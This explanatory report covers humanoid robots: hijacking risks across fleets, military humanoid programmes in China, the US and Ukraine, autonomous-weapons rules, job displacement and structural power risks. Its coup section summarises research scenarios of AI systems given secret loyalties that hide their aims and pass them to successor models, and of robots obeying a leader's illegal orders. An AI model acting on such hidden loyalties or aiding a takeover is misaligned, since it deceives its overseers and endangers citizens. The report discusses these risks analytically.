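An infection tends to die out if each infected robot infects fewer than one other on average. That average is the number of vulnerable robots in range multiplied by the attack's success rate. In a block of flats with one other vulnerable robot in range, it can't exceed 1. In a warehouse with 30 robots in range of each other, an infected robot can reach 29 others, so a success rate of only 10% gives an average of 2.9. Few humanoids are kept in flats today, so an infection that spreads only at close range would mostly threaten laboratories, shows and warehouses. An attack through the manufacturer's servers doesn't need the robots to be near each other.

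Mixed fleets also limit the damage. If ten makers with completely separate software each supplied 100,000 of the million robots, and each fleet had the same 1 in 100,000 chance of a shared failure, an average of ten robots would still fail each year. Shared failures would happen about ten times as often as with a single fleet, but each would almost always stop only one maker's robots and leave the other 900,000 working. Even the Wuhan failure stopped only about a tenth of the city's fleet of more than 1,000 cars, according to Singh in *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*.

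A hijacked humanoid has to recharge, and its owner can unplug the charger or close a door to keep the robot out. These limits help against long attacks, but they do little to stop an attack that lasts ten seconds or to protect someone who can't get out of bed without the robot.

Requiring physical access protects a fleet of robots only if breaking into one reveals nothing useful about the others. The attack on Shark vacuums required physical access to just one, which the attacker could buy in a shop. Other proposals, such as installing updates only through a cable, would also close some of the remote routes.

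The small number of humanoids is probably the best protection against a mass attack for now, but it will weaken every year that sales grow. The lack of known attacks is less reassuring, partly because there have been so few robots to attack and partly because spying leaves no visible damage. A stranger watching through one household's robot seems a much more realistic danger today than a robot uprising directed from abroad. Variety between makers could remain a protection as fleets grow, but robots from different brands may run the same AI model or depend on the same online service, and one flaw could then affect them all.

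## Can civilian humanoids become weapons, and would that make war more likely?

An army can buy a humanoid instead of hijacking one. The Chinese and American militaries are paying for research on humanoids, which makes these robots dual-use in the narrow sense of having civilian and military uses. An American company has sent two humanoids to Ukraine to carry supplies. No public report up to late November 2026 seems to describe an armed humanoid in combat, though Ukraine already fights with armed robots on wheels and tracks.

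### How a civilian humanoid could become a weapon

A humanoid that carries boxes is harder for arms-export officials to classify than a tank, which is already a weapon when it leaves the factory. In a commentary for allAfrica, AI governance researcher Fundi Skweyiya-Gushu explains that such a robot could enter a country for logistics or disaster response and gain military significance later. Its owner might change its software, sensors or communications, or give it a different job. Many governments couldn't check for themselves what an update had changed.

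A humanoid's hands could make it easier to turn into a weapon. A wheeled robot has to have a gun fitted to it, whereas a humanoid with good enough hands could pick up an ordinary rifle. Mike LeBlanc, a former US marine who co-founded Foundation Future Industries, which sent robots to Ukraine, says in CBN's *Could Robot Warriors Save Lives?* that the company's humanoids will get into Humvees, pick up M4 rifles and stand behind heavy machine guns. An army could then use the weapons and vehicles it already has. An arms inspector might not be able to tell such a robot from a warehouse robot by examining its body, because the difference would be in its software.

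Writing that software would still take a lot of work, because the robot would have to aim, keep its balance on rubble and tell a soldier from a child with a toy gun. But civilian developers are already working on much of the other software it would need. A robotics researcher writing for Down To Earth, an Indian magazine, points out that a robot needs the same basic abilities to pull a casualty out of a ruined building as to enter the building and kill the soldiers inside.

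### What Reuters found in Chinese military records

In September 2026, Reuters published a review of more than 100 Chinese procurement notices, academic studies, patents and other records. According to the report, which Asharq Al-Awsat carried as *From Dance Floor to War*, Chinese military research on humanoids gained momentum in 2025 and 2026.

The most detailed plan comes from an August 2025 study by researchers at the National University of Defense Technology, the Chinese army's leading research university. They modelled an attack on an enemy-occupied building. Six "combat robots", divided between two assault teams, would work with soldiers to clear the building room by room. The robots could be humanoids, robot dogs or unmanned vehicles. The researchers assumed equipment they thought could be available within five to ten years. They didn't specify the robots' weapons, when the robots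 could open fire or what they should do if they met a civilian. The last omission is serious because, in a city, civilians may still be inside the buildings.

The purchases Reuters found are modest. In May 2025 the army invited bids to supply one humanoid, with installation and training. A notice four months later, with a contact address at the same university, was for a system to improve a humanoid's perception and handling. Reuters couldn't determine whether anyone supplied either. In June 2026 the army set aside roughly $300,000 for a system to produce labelled data from cameras, radar and motion sensors, partly to show which kinds of terrain humanoids can cross.

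That sum would rent three American humanoids for a year at about $100,000 each, the price given in Politis' *Humanoid Combat Robots Could Deploy as Soon as 2027*. It is a research budget, far too small to equip a fighting force. What the army wants to buy is more revealing than the amount, because robot developers everywhere are short of training data, and data from kitchens and factories won't teach a robot to cross a trench.

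Norinco, a state-owned arms manufacturer, has built a full-size humanoid robot called Fuxi. Norinco says Fuxi can handle sentry duty, patrols, reconnaissance and dangerous jobs, and that a person can steer it through the company's teleoperation system, so the robot needn't make every decision itself. The company didn't respond to Reuters.

Reuters found no evidence that China has deployed an armed humanoid with an operational unit. Humanoids still use a lot of energy and are unreliable outside controlled demonstrations. Malcolm Davis, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, thinks they aren't practical on the battlefield today but could be in five to ten years. Wang Yonghua, a researcher at China's Academy of Military Sciences, predicts that humanoids "will stream onto the battlefield", but only if engineers solve problems of movement, perception and intelligence, and manufacturers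 lower the cost.

Civilian companies are working on all of those problems, and China's army is following their work. Two days after the World Humanoid Robot Games ended in Beijing in August 2026, the army's official newspaper called for researchers to move the technology from laboratories to military training grounds faster. China makes most of the world's humanoids, so its army has more civilian suppliers to draw on than any other army.

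### The US Army's competition and the Phantom robot

In 2025 the US Army launched a competition to develop "militarized humanoid capabilities". Its list of possible roles included scouting, clearing obstacles, handling hazardous materials and fighting in cities. It chose five winners from 103 proposals, according to TechSpot's *US Army backs humanoid robot with ballistic protection for future battlefield missions* (2026).

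Alex, from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, was the only complete robot among the five winners. It has 29 joints, some protection against bullets or fragments, and a control system that combines AI with a human operator. The others were two power systems, a set of touch sensors for fingertips, and software. Short battery life and a poor sense of touch also limit civilian humanoids, so the army's prize money may help produce better care robots. The competition offered up to $1.25 million for follow-on contracts, which is again a research budget.

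Foundation Future Industries, a San Francisco company whose investors include the US president's son Eric Trump, builds humanoids called Phantom for both factories and armed forces. In February 2026 it sent two Phantom MK-1 robots to Ukraine, according to bzh.life's *В Україну відправили двох гуманоїдних роботів Phantom*, a Ukrainian summary of a TIME report. The robots were tested there on non-combat tasks, such as moving supplies and mapping the insides of buildings.

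In the trials, the robots could carry only about 20 kg, weren't waterproof and had too little battery life for large-scale use, as Thubron reports in *A Trump-linked startup is sending humanoid robots to the Ukraine battlefield*. They also needed stronger joints and the ability to get up after a fall. The company says the next model can carry up to 91 kg and withstand rain and dust, according to InternetUA's *Випробування в Україні допомогли вдосконалити робота Phantom MK2* (2026). The company plans to begin production in early 2027.

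Foundation's chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, expects to start testing the robots with weapons in 2027. The MK-1 can supposedly already handle pistols, shotguns and rifles like the M-16, but a robot that can hold a rifle can't necessarily hit the right target with it. The company has also planned trials with the US Marines in which robots would place explosives on doors so that marines don't have to.

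The company's position on human control isn't entirely clear. InternetUA reports that it supports military use as long as a person makes the final decision to use force. But Pathak also told CNBC that the robots will need to make fully autonomous decisions in some situations where time is short, according to Zambian Observer's *Ukraine begins testing humanoid combat robots from the US*. Time is nearly always short under fire, so this exception could cover a large share of decisions to shoot.

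The company's timetable is also open to doubt. It has $24 million in research contracts with the US Army, Navy and Air Force and hopes to build 30,000 robots a year, but in late October 2026 it reportedly ran short of cash and paid its staff late. Ukraine's timetable is ambitious too. In September 2026 its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, set a goal of getting a humanoid into combat within six months, according to YAC News' *Fedorov, architect of Ukraine's Army of Drones, launches an Army of Robots* (2026). That deadline falls at about the end of March 2027, when the improved Phantom should only just be entering production.

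### Would an army choose a humanoid?

Any armed robot can spare soldiers' lives, whatever its shape. Antena 3's *Soldații ruși, ținuți șase săptămâni la distanță de o ”armă secretă*, a Romanian summary of a report in The Telegraph, describes a Ukrainian vehicle about the size of a lawnmower with a heavy machine gun. Its operators can control it from up to 24 km away. The unit's commander says that it helped to hold off Russian troops for 45 days, at positions that would normally need three to six soldiers. If so, it spared between

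45 × 3 = 135 and 45 × 6 = 270

soldier-days at the front. The saving was a little smaller in practice, because a crew about 4 km behind the line had to service the vehicle every two days. The account comes from the unit that uses the robot, and nobody seems to have checked it independently.

The main argument for giving a military robot a human shape is that it could fight inside buildings. In open country, tracked vehicles carry more, have thicker armour and use less energy than humanoids, as the researcher in Down To Earth acknowledges. But a tracked robot can't easily climb a ladder, turn a door handle or drive a captured truck. Kateryna Bondar, of the American think tank CSIS, also thinks humanoids could have an advantage in some urban fighting, because of stairwells, basements and narrow corridors. Robot dogs can already climb many staircases, so a humanoid's main advantage over them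 would be its hands.

Parakilas (2026), in *Could humanoid robots replace soldiers on the battlefield?*, argues that wheeled and tracked robots are simpler and cheaper, and that their lower profile may help them survive. Endurance is another difficulty, because a humanoid spends energy just standing up. The new Phantom has a battery of 3 kilowatt-hours. If it used 500 watts on average, which is a guess, one charge would last six hours. Guarding a position for 45 days would then take

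45 × 24 / 6 = 180 charges

while the armed vehicle went back for servicing about 22 times.

The cost of carrying supplies under fire depends on how often the enemy destroys the robot:

cost per kilogram = price of robot × chance of losing it on a trip / load

Military customers pay about $100,000 for a Phantom. If one trip in ten ends in the loss of the robot, the MK-1, which carries 20 kg, costs $500 in lost robots per kilogram delivered. The new model carries 91 kg, which would lower that to about $110 if the price stays the same. At the same loss rate, a wheeled carrier that cost half as much as the new Phantom and took twice the load would cost about $27 per kilogram. This comparison only applies where both machines can reach the soldiers, and the wheeled carrier couldn't reach soldiers up a flight of stairs.

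Sending robots without soldiers doesn't guarantee success either. In November 2026, Ukraine attacked Russian positions with 28 armed ground robots and no soldiers, and Russian drones defeated the attack (Axe, 2026, *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*). Seven months earlier, President Zelensky had claimed that ground robots and drones alone had taken a Russian position and captured soldiers (Antena 3, *Imagini în premieră*).

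An army that wanted humanoids would probably use a few of them alongside many cheaper machines. Wheeled robots could carry the humanoids to a building, where the humanoids could open the doors. Pathak similarly argues that humanoids make sense only for missions that need precision, because bombs destroy things more cheaply. He adds that a humanoid could complete some missions with less harm to civilians than an air strike. That is possible. A robot could hold its fire when a frightened soldier might not, because nobody dies if the robot waits too long. But it would have to recognise civilians reliably, and its commanders would have to be willing to lose it.

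### Would robot soldiers make war more likely?

Robots that save soldiers' lives could still cost more lives overall if they made wars more frequent. The argument has five steps:

1. An army that sends robots loses fewer of its own soldiers.
2. Leaders pay a lower political price for using force when fewer of their own soldiers die.
3. They therefore use force in some disputes that they would otherwise have settled or left alone.
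4. Machines on both sides react faster than leaders can consult each other, so a small clash can grow into a large one.
5. Rival states buy robots to avoid falling behind, and more governments then face the temptation in step 3.

This is a structural risk, because it doesn't require any robot to malfunction or disobey. In December 2024, 166 states voted for a United Nations resolution on autonomous weapons that warns of an arms race, miscalculation, escalation and a lower threshold for conflict, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024). The vote is good evidence that governments are worried, but it doesn't show that the danger is real. Experts in TIME's report on Phantom warn that humanoid soldiers could lower the political and ethical barriers to starting a war and make it less clear who is responsible for abuses.

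A crude model helps to show what the argument depends on. Suppose that a leader attacks when

p × W > D + M

Here p is the chance of winning and W is what victory is worth to the leader. D is the political damage that soldiers' deaths would cause, and M is the cost of the robots. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Who has robots | p × W | D + M | Does the leader attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
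| Neither side | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | 60 + 0 = 60 | No |
| Only the attacker | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | 20 + 10 = 30 | Yes |
| Both sides | 0.25 × 100 = 25 | 20 + 10 = 30 | No |

Steps 1 to 3 describe the change from the first row to the second, in which robots cut the cost of attacking and change nothing else. In the third row the defender also has robots, which halves the attacker's chance of winning, and the outcome is again peace. The failed assault by 28 robots looks like the third row, though it was one battle in a war already under way. If robots helped attackers more than defenders, the third row could also end in war. The argument is therefore most convincing for a rich state considering an attack on a poor one without robots.

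The individual steps are also open to objection. An enemy that can't kill soldiers at the front may attack the operators, the factories that build the robots or the cities behind them, so step 1 may hold only for a while. In step 2, soldiers' deaths serve as a useful restraint on their leaders, which is an uncomfortable thing to want. LeBlanc replies to people who find robot soldiers frightening that the alternative is someone's son or daughter. That is a strong answer for Ukraine, which didn't choose its war, but a weaker one for a government deciding whether to start a war.

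For years, drones have let states use force without risking pilots, but the evidence from them is hard to interpret. The war in Ukraine is weak evidence about step 2, because Russia invaded with large numbers of soldiers. One well-known case even suggests the opposite. In June 2019, Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike. He said the expected 150 deaths would have been out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. He would have found it much harder to hold back if a pilot had died. Uncrewed aircraft may therefore make clashes more likely but less likely to escalate.

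Humanoids could eventually lower the threshold for war more than drones do, because they could replace soldiers in work that drones can't do. A drone can destroy a building, but it can't search it, guard it or run a checkpoint outside it for a year. Governments that want to hold territory still have to send soldiers, and some of them die. Humanoids could spare those soldiers, but they would have to be far more capable than today's robots. They also couldn't refuse an order, which is a danger both in war and within a country.

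Step 4 seems weak for humanoids, because they walk at a few kilometres an hour and give leaders much more time to respond than a missile does. The greater danger is probably that people will lose control of the robots during a fight. Parakilas lists communications and electronic warfare among the main obstacles to using ground robots at the front. When the enemy jams a teleoperated robot's signal, the robot can either stop or carry on by itself. Baidu's driverless taxis, for example, stopped in the road when they lost their connection in Wuhan. An army won't want robots that the enemy can stop with a radio transmitter, so jamming gives it a strong reason to let the robots choose their own targets.

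Step 5 has the most direct support. LeBlanc says it makes little sense to hold off if your adversaries will invest in the technology anyway, and Chinese planners could cite his company's research as a reason to continue their own. So far this is a race between small research programmes, and it would be easier to slow down now than after either army has bought thousands of robots.

### The rules on autonomous weapons

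No treaty deals specifically with humanoid or autonomous weapons. The general laws of war apply to them, so an army using them must distinguish soldiers from civilians and must not attack people who are wounded or surrendering. Surrender might be especially hard for a robot to recognise. A man who drops his rifle and reaches into his jacket could be looking for a white handkerchief or a grenade, and a soldier would judge which from the context.

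The International Committee of the Red Cross promotes the laws of war and has campaigned for new rules. Its *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* defines autonomous weapons as those that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. An armed humanoid that a person steers and fires by remote control is therefore not an autonomous weapon. A software update that let it select and fire at targets without human intervention could make it one without changing its appearance.

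US policy on such weapons, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, requires legal review and realistic testing, and commanders and operators must be able to exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force. The summary of TIME's report describes the American rule more strictly, as allowing automated systems to attack only after a person gives permission. These standards differ because a commander who orders a robot to enter a building and shoot anyone carrying a rifle has exercised judgement but hasn't approved any particular shot. The directive also applies only to American forces, and the department that wrote it can change it.

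China's defence ministry said in March 2026 that AI-powered weapons should remain under human control. A July 2025 article in the Chinese army's newspaper discussed letting humanoids fire on a living target after a person verified it, which is at least compatible with the ministry's statement. Countries have no obvious way to check each other's promises of human control, because an outsider can't tell by looking at a robot whether its software requires human approval to fire.

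The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a binding treaty that would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. In a working paper for talks in August and September, the ICRC (2026) recommends a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly. Other autonomous weapons could attack only things that are military by nature, such as tanks. Under these rules, an autonomous humanoid could destroy an empty tank but couldn't clear a building of enemy soldiers. An army could still send in a humanoid under remote control.

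States could have started negotiating such a treaty in Geneva in November 2026, at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention has 128 member states, and any one of them can block a decision. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed negotiating a set of rules, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report. After five days, the conference agreed only to spend two years on the "elaboration" of an international instrument.

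The final text avoids the word "negotiation" because some states rejected it, according to Notizie.it's *Armi autonome letali* (2026). Russia held up the formal sessions for much of the week by objecting to observers such as the European Union. Two EU diplomats said that the United States, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. A group of government experts will report to a meeting in 2028. It can recommend the instrument's legal status, including that of a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

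The UN's disarmament chief called the result a "significant achievement", while the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity. The Red Cross seems closer to the truth, since states have discussed the subject for more than ten years without agreeing to negotiate. If Foundation keeps to its timetable, it will test armed humanoids at least a year before the experts report.

Supporters of a treaty could try the UN General Assembly instead, where no state has a veto. In October 2026, 163 states in one of its committees backed a call for negotiations. But a treaty binds only the states that join it. In December 2025, the United States and Russia were among five states that voted against a resolution on military AI, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. A treaty without them could still make autonomous weapons less respectable,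 but the countries most interested in building them would remain free to do so.

### Open research and the makers' pledge

Technology also moves from armies to civilian companies, and sometimes back again. In August 2026, Reuters reported that Unitree had based its most successful robot dogs on work funded by the US military. Ben Katz, an engineer on that work, says the dimensions of Unitree's Go series match those of the Mini Cheetah robot he helped develop at MIT almost "to the millimeter" (The Standard, *How U.S. military funding propelled China's robot dogs*).

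Unitree designed its robot dogs using research from a US Army programme that ran from 2010 to 2020, according to El Español's *La china Unitree aprovecha un proyecto militar de EEUU para diseñar perros* (2026). Around 2016 the researchers replaced heavy gearboxes with motors placed directly in the robot's limbs. They published their findings for anyone to use, so Unitree did nothing underhand. Within about six months of publication, sellers on Asian shopping sites were offering parts built to the designs. Unitree's Go2 went on sale in 2023 for $1,600. Chinese state television has since shown another Unitree robot carrying a weapon alongside troops on an exercise.

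Righetti and Boulanin cite other cases to argue that open robotics research lowers the barriers to military use. They note that ROS, a widely used set of free robot software, now has a military version. Ukrainian manufacturers use Betaflight, free flight software, in drones that explode on their targets. The Islamic State group has combined shop-bought drones with free software for its attacks. Most of these examples involve drones, which are easier to build than humanoids. A militia that downloaded a program for walking would still need a robot to run it on, though present prices make that less of an obstacle than it used to be.

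They nevertheless think that closing research indiscriminately would be very damaging, because openness speeds up progress and lets scientists check each other's work. They suggest that researchers score a project from 1 to 3 for the likelihood of misuse and from 1 to 3 for its severity, and multiply the two:

risk = likelihood × severity

A theoretical paper on how robots balance might score 1 × 2 = 2, and researchers could simply publish it. Finished software that lets any humanoid search a building might score 2 × 3 = 6. Its developers could release it in stages, leave out some functions, or give it only to people who prove their identity and explain how they plan to use it. These scores are guesses, as real ones would be. Righetti and Boulanin accept that such judgements are partly subjective and recommend involving people with different interests. They also want universities to teach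 students about dual-use risks, funders to reward risk assessments, and the profession to agree on uses it won't support.

Such a system probably wouldn't have kept the Mini Cheetah's design from Unitree, since a new kind of leg motor was unlikely to look dangerous in 2016. None of the American researchers who spoke to Reuters wanted to keep such work secret, and they thought the government should help companies bring it to market faster. Secrecy might have delayed Unitree, but it would also have withheld the design from American firms. Unitree's low prices also depend heavily on China's component factories and subsidies. Restrictions seem more promising for ready-to-use software than for basic research.

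In 2022, six robotics companies, including Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics and Unitree, published an open letter that opposed putting weapons on general-purpose robots and called for regulation. Unitree still says its robots are for civilian use. In June 2026 the Pentagon added it to a list of Chinese military companies, and the armed robot on television was one of its models. This doesn't prove that Unitree broke its pledge, because a customer can buy a robot and add a gun. The company sold about 18,000 robot dogs and 5,500 humanoids in 2025 and could hardly track each one.

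Manufacturers can put such a promise into their terms of sale, as Boston Dynamics has done. They can then sue a customer who arms a robot, or cut off the customer's software updates. This could work against a private buyer, but a company would find it much harder to refuse its own country's army. The letter also doesn't bind companies that want military customers, such as Foundation, which was set up two years after the letter appeared.

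## Could obedient, working systems still destabilise a society?

Structural risks can arise even when every machine works properly and nobody has hacked it. For example, a care agency may close because its rivals' robots are cheaper. The two structural risks that cause most concern are that people will lose their incomes and that rulers and employers will stop needing people's cooperation.

### What happens to jobs when a robot takes over a task

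A machine seldom takes over a whole job at once, so economists usually think about individual tasks. MIT Sloan describes two opposing effects. The displacement effect is the loss of work when machines take over people's tasks, and the productivity effect is the gain when machines make work easier or create new tasks.

Suppose a care agency has 100 clients, each of whom needs 10 hours of a carer's time a week. It buys robots that do the laundry and cleaning, which took 4 of the 10 hours. The work left for people is

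clients × hours per client that people still do

Suppose a care agency has 100 clients who each need 10 hours of human work a week, and robots cut that to 6. The total falls from 1,000 hours a week to 600. If the agency then cuts its prices and gains 50 clients, the total rises to 150 × 6 = 900. If each client's robot also creates a new task that takes somebody an hour a week, the total is 150 × 7 = 1,050 hours, slightly more than at the start. But the new hours may go to technicians rather than to carers who have lost their jobs.

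The best-known measurement of these effects comes from Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, who studied industrial robots in the United States. These machines weld, paint and pack, and none of them is a humanoid. The economists divided the country into 722 commuting zones, areas within which people live and travel to work, and estimated each zone's exposure to robots from its mix of 19 industries. In simplified form,

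exposure = sum over industries of (share of local workers in the industry × robots added per 1,000 workers in that industry)

Suppose, for example, that carmakers added 10 robots per 1,000 workers and other industries added none. A town where 30% of people make cars would have an exposure of 3 robots per 1,000 workers, and a town where 2% do would have an exposure of 0.2. If employment fell more in the first town than in the second, robots may be the reason.

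Acemoglu and Restrepo checked whether car towns were already declining before 1990. The zones most exposed to robots after that year had previously followed similar trends to other zones. Exposure to robots was also only weakly related to other likely causes of decline, such as Chinese imports and offshoring.

They found that one more robot per 1,000 workers lowered the share of the population in work by about 0.2 percentage points and wages by about 0.4%, according to MIT News. That amounts to 3.3 workers for each robot. The two figures fit together if about 60% of the population works, because 1,000 workers then belong to a population of about 1,667, and

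1,667 × 0.002 ≈ 3.3

An earlier working paper by Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated the effect on employment at 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points. The national figure is less certain than the local comparisons, because it depends on assumptions about how cheaper goods from one area affect jobs in others.

The total effect on employment was small. The number of robots in the US grew fourfold between 1993 and 2007, to about one per 1,000 workers. That increase of 0.75 per 1,000 implies that employment fell by about 0.15 percentage points, or one or two people in every thousand. The losses were much heavier in some places than in others.

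*The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) used a similar method in Germany and also found that robots displaced people in manufacturing, but that new jobs in services fully made up for the loss. Many existing factory workers kept their jobs and took on new tasks in the same plant. Most of the burden fell on young people entering the labour market. The Japanese nursing homes that bought robots didn't employ fewer people either.

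Robots seem to displace people from tasks in both countries, but the countries differ in how much new work follows. Acemoglu told MIT Sloan that automation usually doesn't bring shared prosperity by itself and has to come with other technologies that create jobs.

The newest evidence on AI software also concerns young people. In August 2026, the economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Their paper, whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, doesn't describe a general collapse. The comparison doesn't prove that AI caused the gap, but the gap resembles the German pattern, in which firms keep their experienced staff and hire fewer beginners. Unemployment figures can miss much of this harm because a firm that stops advertising for trainees makes nobody redundant.

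### Could a machine that does both kinds of work break the pattern?

People displaced by earlier machines could usually move to work that machines couldn't do. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues note in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that labour's share of US national income has stayed at around 60% for over a century, despite the inventions of that time. They argue that AI could be different because, unlike a calculator, which only does arithmetic, it competes with people across nearly all mental work.

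An office worker who loses her job to a chatbot can still retrain as a carer or a plumber. A capable humanoid could take those jobs too, which is the main thing a body adds to the argument. The care agency shows why the breadth of a machine's abilities matters so much:

| Hours per client that robots do, out of 10 | Growth in clients needed to keep carers' hours the same |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1.7 times as many |
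| 9 | 10 times as many |
| 9.9 | 100 times as many |
| 10 | No growth is enough |

Lower prices might bring in two-thirds more clients, but not a hundred times as many, because there aren't that many frail people to look after. If robots can also do the new tasks, such as checking other robots, those tasks won't make up for the lost jobs either.

The usual reply is comparative advantage, which is a sound argument that people would still have work but a much weaker one about their pay. Even if robots did everything better than people, there wouldn't be enough of them to do everything, so their owners would use them where they gained most and hire people for the rest. But nobody would have to pay a carer much more than an equally good robot costs. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) cites a rough estimate that humanoids cost about $18 an hour to run, and that mass production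 could bring this below $1, which is too little for a person to live on in a rich country.

Rising wages wouldn't show that the danger had passed. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages grow while machines take over most tasks, then collapse shortly before machines can do all of them. The last tasks that only people can do limit how much the economy can produce, so they pay well until machines can do them too.

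The historical pattern might also survive. Some clients will pay for a human carer because they want human company, and a robot that does 95% of a plumber's job may still need a plumber for the rest. Robots' hands are also improving slowly. AP's *From robot dogs to helpers, China puts robotics ambitions on display* (2026) reports that a robot at the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2026 spent several minutes trying to fold a shirt and failed. Humanoids are unlikely to put many people out of work in the next few years, but their effect is much harder to predict if they become good and cheap.

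If robots replaced carers and builders, the money that now pays those workers would go to whoever owned the robots. Perlo and colleagues imagine a wealthy businesswoman who buys a fleet of humanoids while people without capital have to rent theirs. They think robots could widen inequality in a way that software can't, because growing food and building shelter depend on physical strength. Governments could tax the owners and share out the proceeds, but they might stop if they no longer had to care what everyone else wanted.

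### Why rulers and employers have needed people

A president who wants to cancel an election can't do it alone. The argument that robots would make it easier runs as follows:

1. Rulers need soldiers to guard buildings, officials to carry out orders and workers to pay taxes. Employers need staff.
2. These people can refuse, strike, resign or tell a journalist, so those in charge must keep enough of them willing.
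3. Robots and AI could do the same work without being able to refuse.
4. Those in charge could then ignore most people's wishes at much less risk to themselves.

Davidson and colleagues point out that even dictators depend on others, and that soldiers have often refused to help with coups. A small calculation shows how strong a check this can be. If a coup needs 20 officers to obey, and each has a 90% chance of obeying independently of the others, the chance that all of them do is

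0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%

If 20 robots running identical software replaced the officers, they would all make the same decision, so the chance that all of them obey would be 90%. Real officers aren't independent either, since they watch what the others do, and a coup can survive a few refusals. But identical software removes the differences in conscience that make a human army unreliable for a coup. If the shared software instead reliably refused to take part in coups, the president would have no obedient officers to fall back on, and the robots would be a better check than people.

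Davidson and colleagues identify three ways in which advanced AI could make coups more likely. The first is that AI systems could be openly loyal to a leader. In one of their scenarios, an army under pressure from a rival power hurries to buy robots to replace its soldiers. The head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief. Their developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but don't settle which takes priority, so in some situations the robots follow his illegal orders.

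The second is secret loyalty. The head of an AI company could have its systems train their successors to serve him while appearing to serve everyone. Each generation would pass this loyalty on to the next until some of the systems were running military robots. Researchers have already trained models that hide their aims, but Davidson and colleagues say this deception is basic and easy to discover. They think it would currently be very difficult to give a prominent system a secret loyalty without anyone noticing.

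The third is exclusive access, in which a few people keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan, persuade and hack. Hacking into an army's robots would count as a takeover. In the other two cases nobody needs to break in, because whoever gives the orders is authorised to give them or built the system.

A coup may need only a small force. Davidson and colleagues note that some have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other troops from intervening. Replacing a tenth of an army with robots might therefore carry more than a tenth of the risk of replacing all of it.

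These risks all depend on AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as strategy and weapons design. The Phantom robots sent to Ukraine couldn't cope with rain, so they would have been little use in a coup. Davidson and colleagues claim that such an AI could exist within 5 or 10 years, and that preparations have to start early because a leader who already controls the machines can block new rules.

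### Losing influence without a coup

Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower route, which they call gradual disempowerment, that doesn't require anyone to want power. Each firm replaces staff because its competitors do, and each government automates its offices to save money. As a result, people lose the ability to influence the economy, the culture and the state.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that these institutions serve people fairly well today because people vote and choose what to buy, and because the institutions can't run without human work. They think the second reason matters more than most people realise, since no society has ever had to do without human work. A government that relies on income tax has a financial reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and employed. If most of its revenue came from companies that run robots, it could neglect its citizens without losing much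 money.

Rentier states, whose governments live on income such as oil revenues, provide partial evidence for this. Kulveit and colleagues say such governments depend less on their citizens and can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. They contrast these states with South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments needed educated workers and democracy followed about two generations later.

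Oil doesn't always have this effect, though. Norway grew rich on it and stayed a democracy, probably because it had strong democratic institutions before it found any. A country that has independent courts and a free press before the robots arrive therefore seems much safer than one that hopes to create them afterwards.

The most obvious remedy is to pay everyone a share of the robots' output. Kulveit and colleagues object that people would stop depending on employers only to depend on the state for their whole income, just when the state no longer depended on them for taxes. A government could cut off payments to people who protested. People without wages would still need money from somewhere, so the objection is a reason to choose the form of the payments carefully rather than to reject them. Shares that citizens own outright would be harder to withdraw than a monthly grant.

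They also argue that people might not notice in time. In their milder scenario, the economy grows, crime falls and public services improve, while elections continue but decide less and less. In the harsher one, machines outbid people for land and energy, and some people can't afford necessities even though the country looks rich.

It is hard to know how likely any of this is, because *Gradual Disempowerment* reasons from incentives and historical comparisons, and no country has replaced enough of its workers to test it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. That is a weakness, because mass unemployment might interrupt progress, for example by leading voters to elect a party that taxes or bans robots. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that robot companies would by then have the money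 to influence the election.

### Robot police

The argument about refusal is closest to being practical in police work. At the Beijing conference in August 2026, Norinco showed its Fuxi humanoids carrying shields and batons. They can imitate police baton movements and push people back with a shield, according to Minfin's *Китай випробовує гуманоїдних роботів* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on Japan's Kyodo News. Developers trained them on movement data from the armed police. The robots are still in trials, and nothing shown in public suggests that they decide for themselves when to use force.

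*NORINCO to debut Fuxi special-purpose humanoid robot* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, also reports NORINCO's claims that Fuxi can identify people, raise an alarm and move in formation with others.

Pushing someone with a shield takes much less skill than dressing a frail man or folding a shirt. Humanoids may therefore be useful for crowd control before they are useful for care, though most people would prefer the opposite.

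Police already use other machines. The Chinese company Nexwise sells a robot dog that fires a net to restrain a suspect. Global Times' *Chinese firms showcase robots’ potential in aviation, security and military applications* (2026) gives the net's range as 5 to 10 metres and describes how the dog identifies the target, a person controls the launcher remotely, and officers deal with the suspect. The Straits Times' *How to catch a baddie* reports that Nexwise has trained the dog to respond on its own to more than 200 situations, and that it will fire at someone who raises a knife. Both accounts could be accurate if the dog has more than one setting, but a bystander could not tell which one was on. Nexwise has sold the dog to 30 Chinese cities and exports its products to more than 20 countries.

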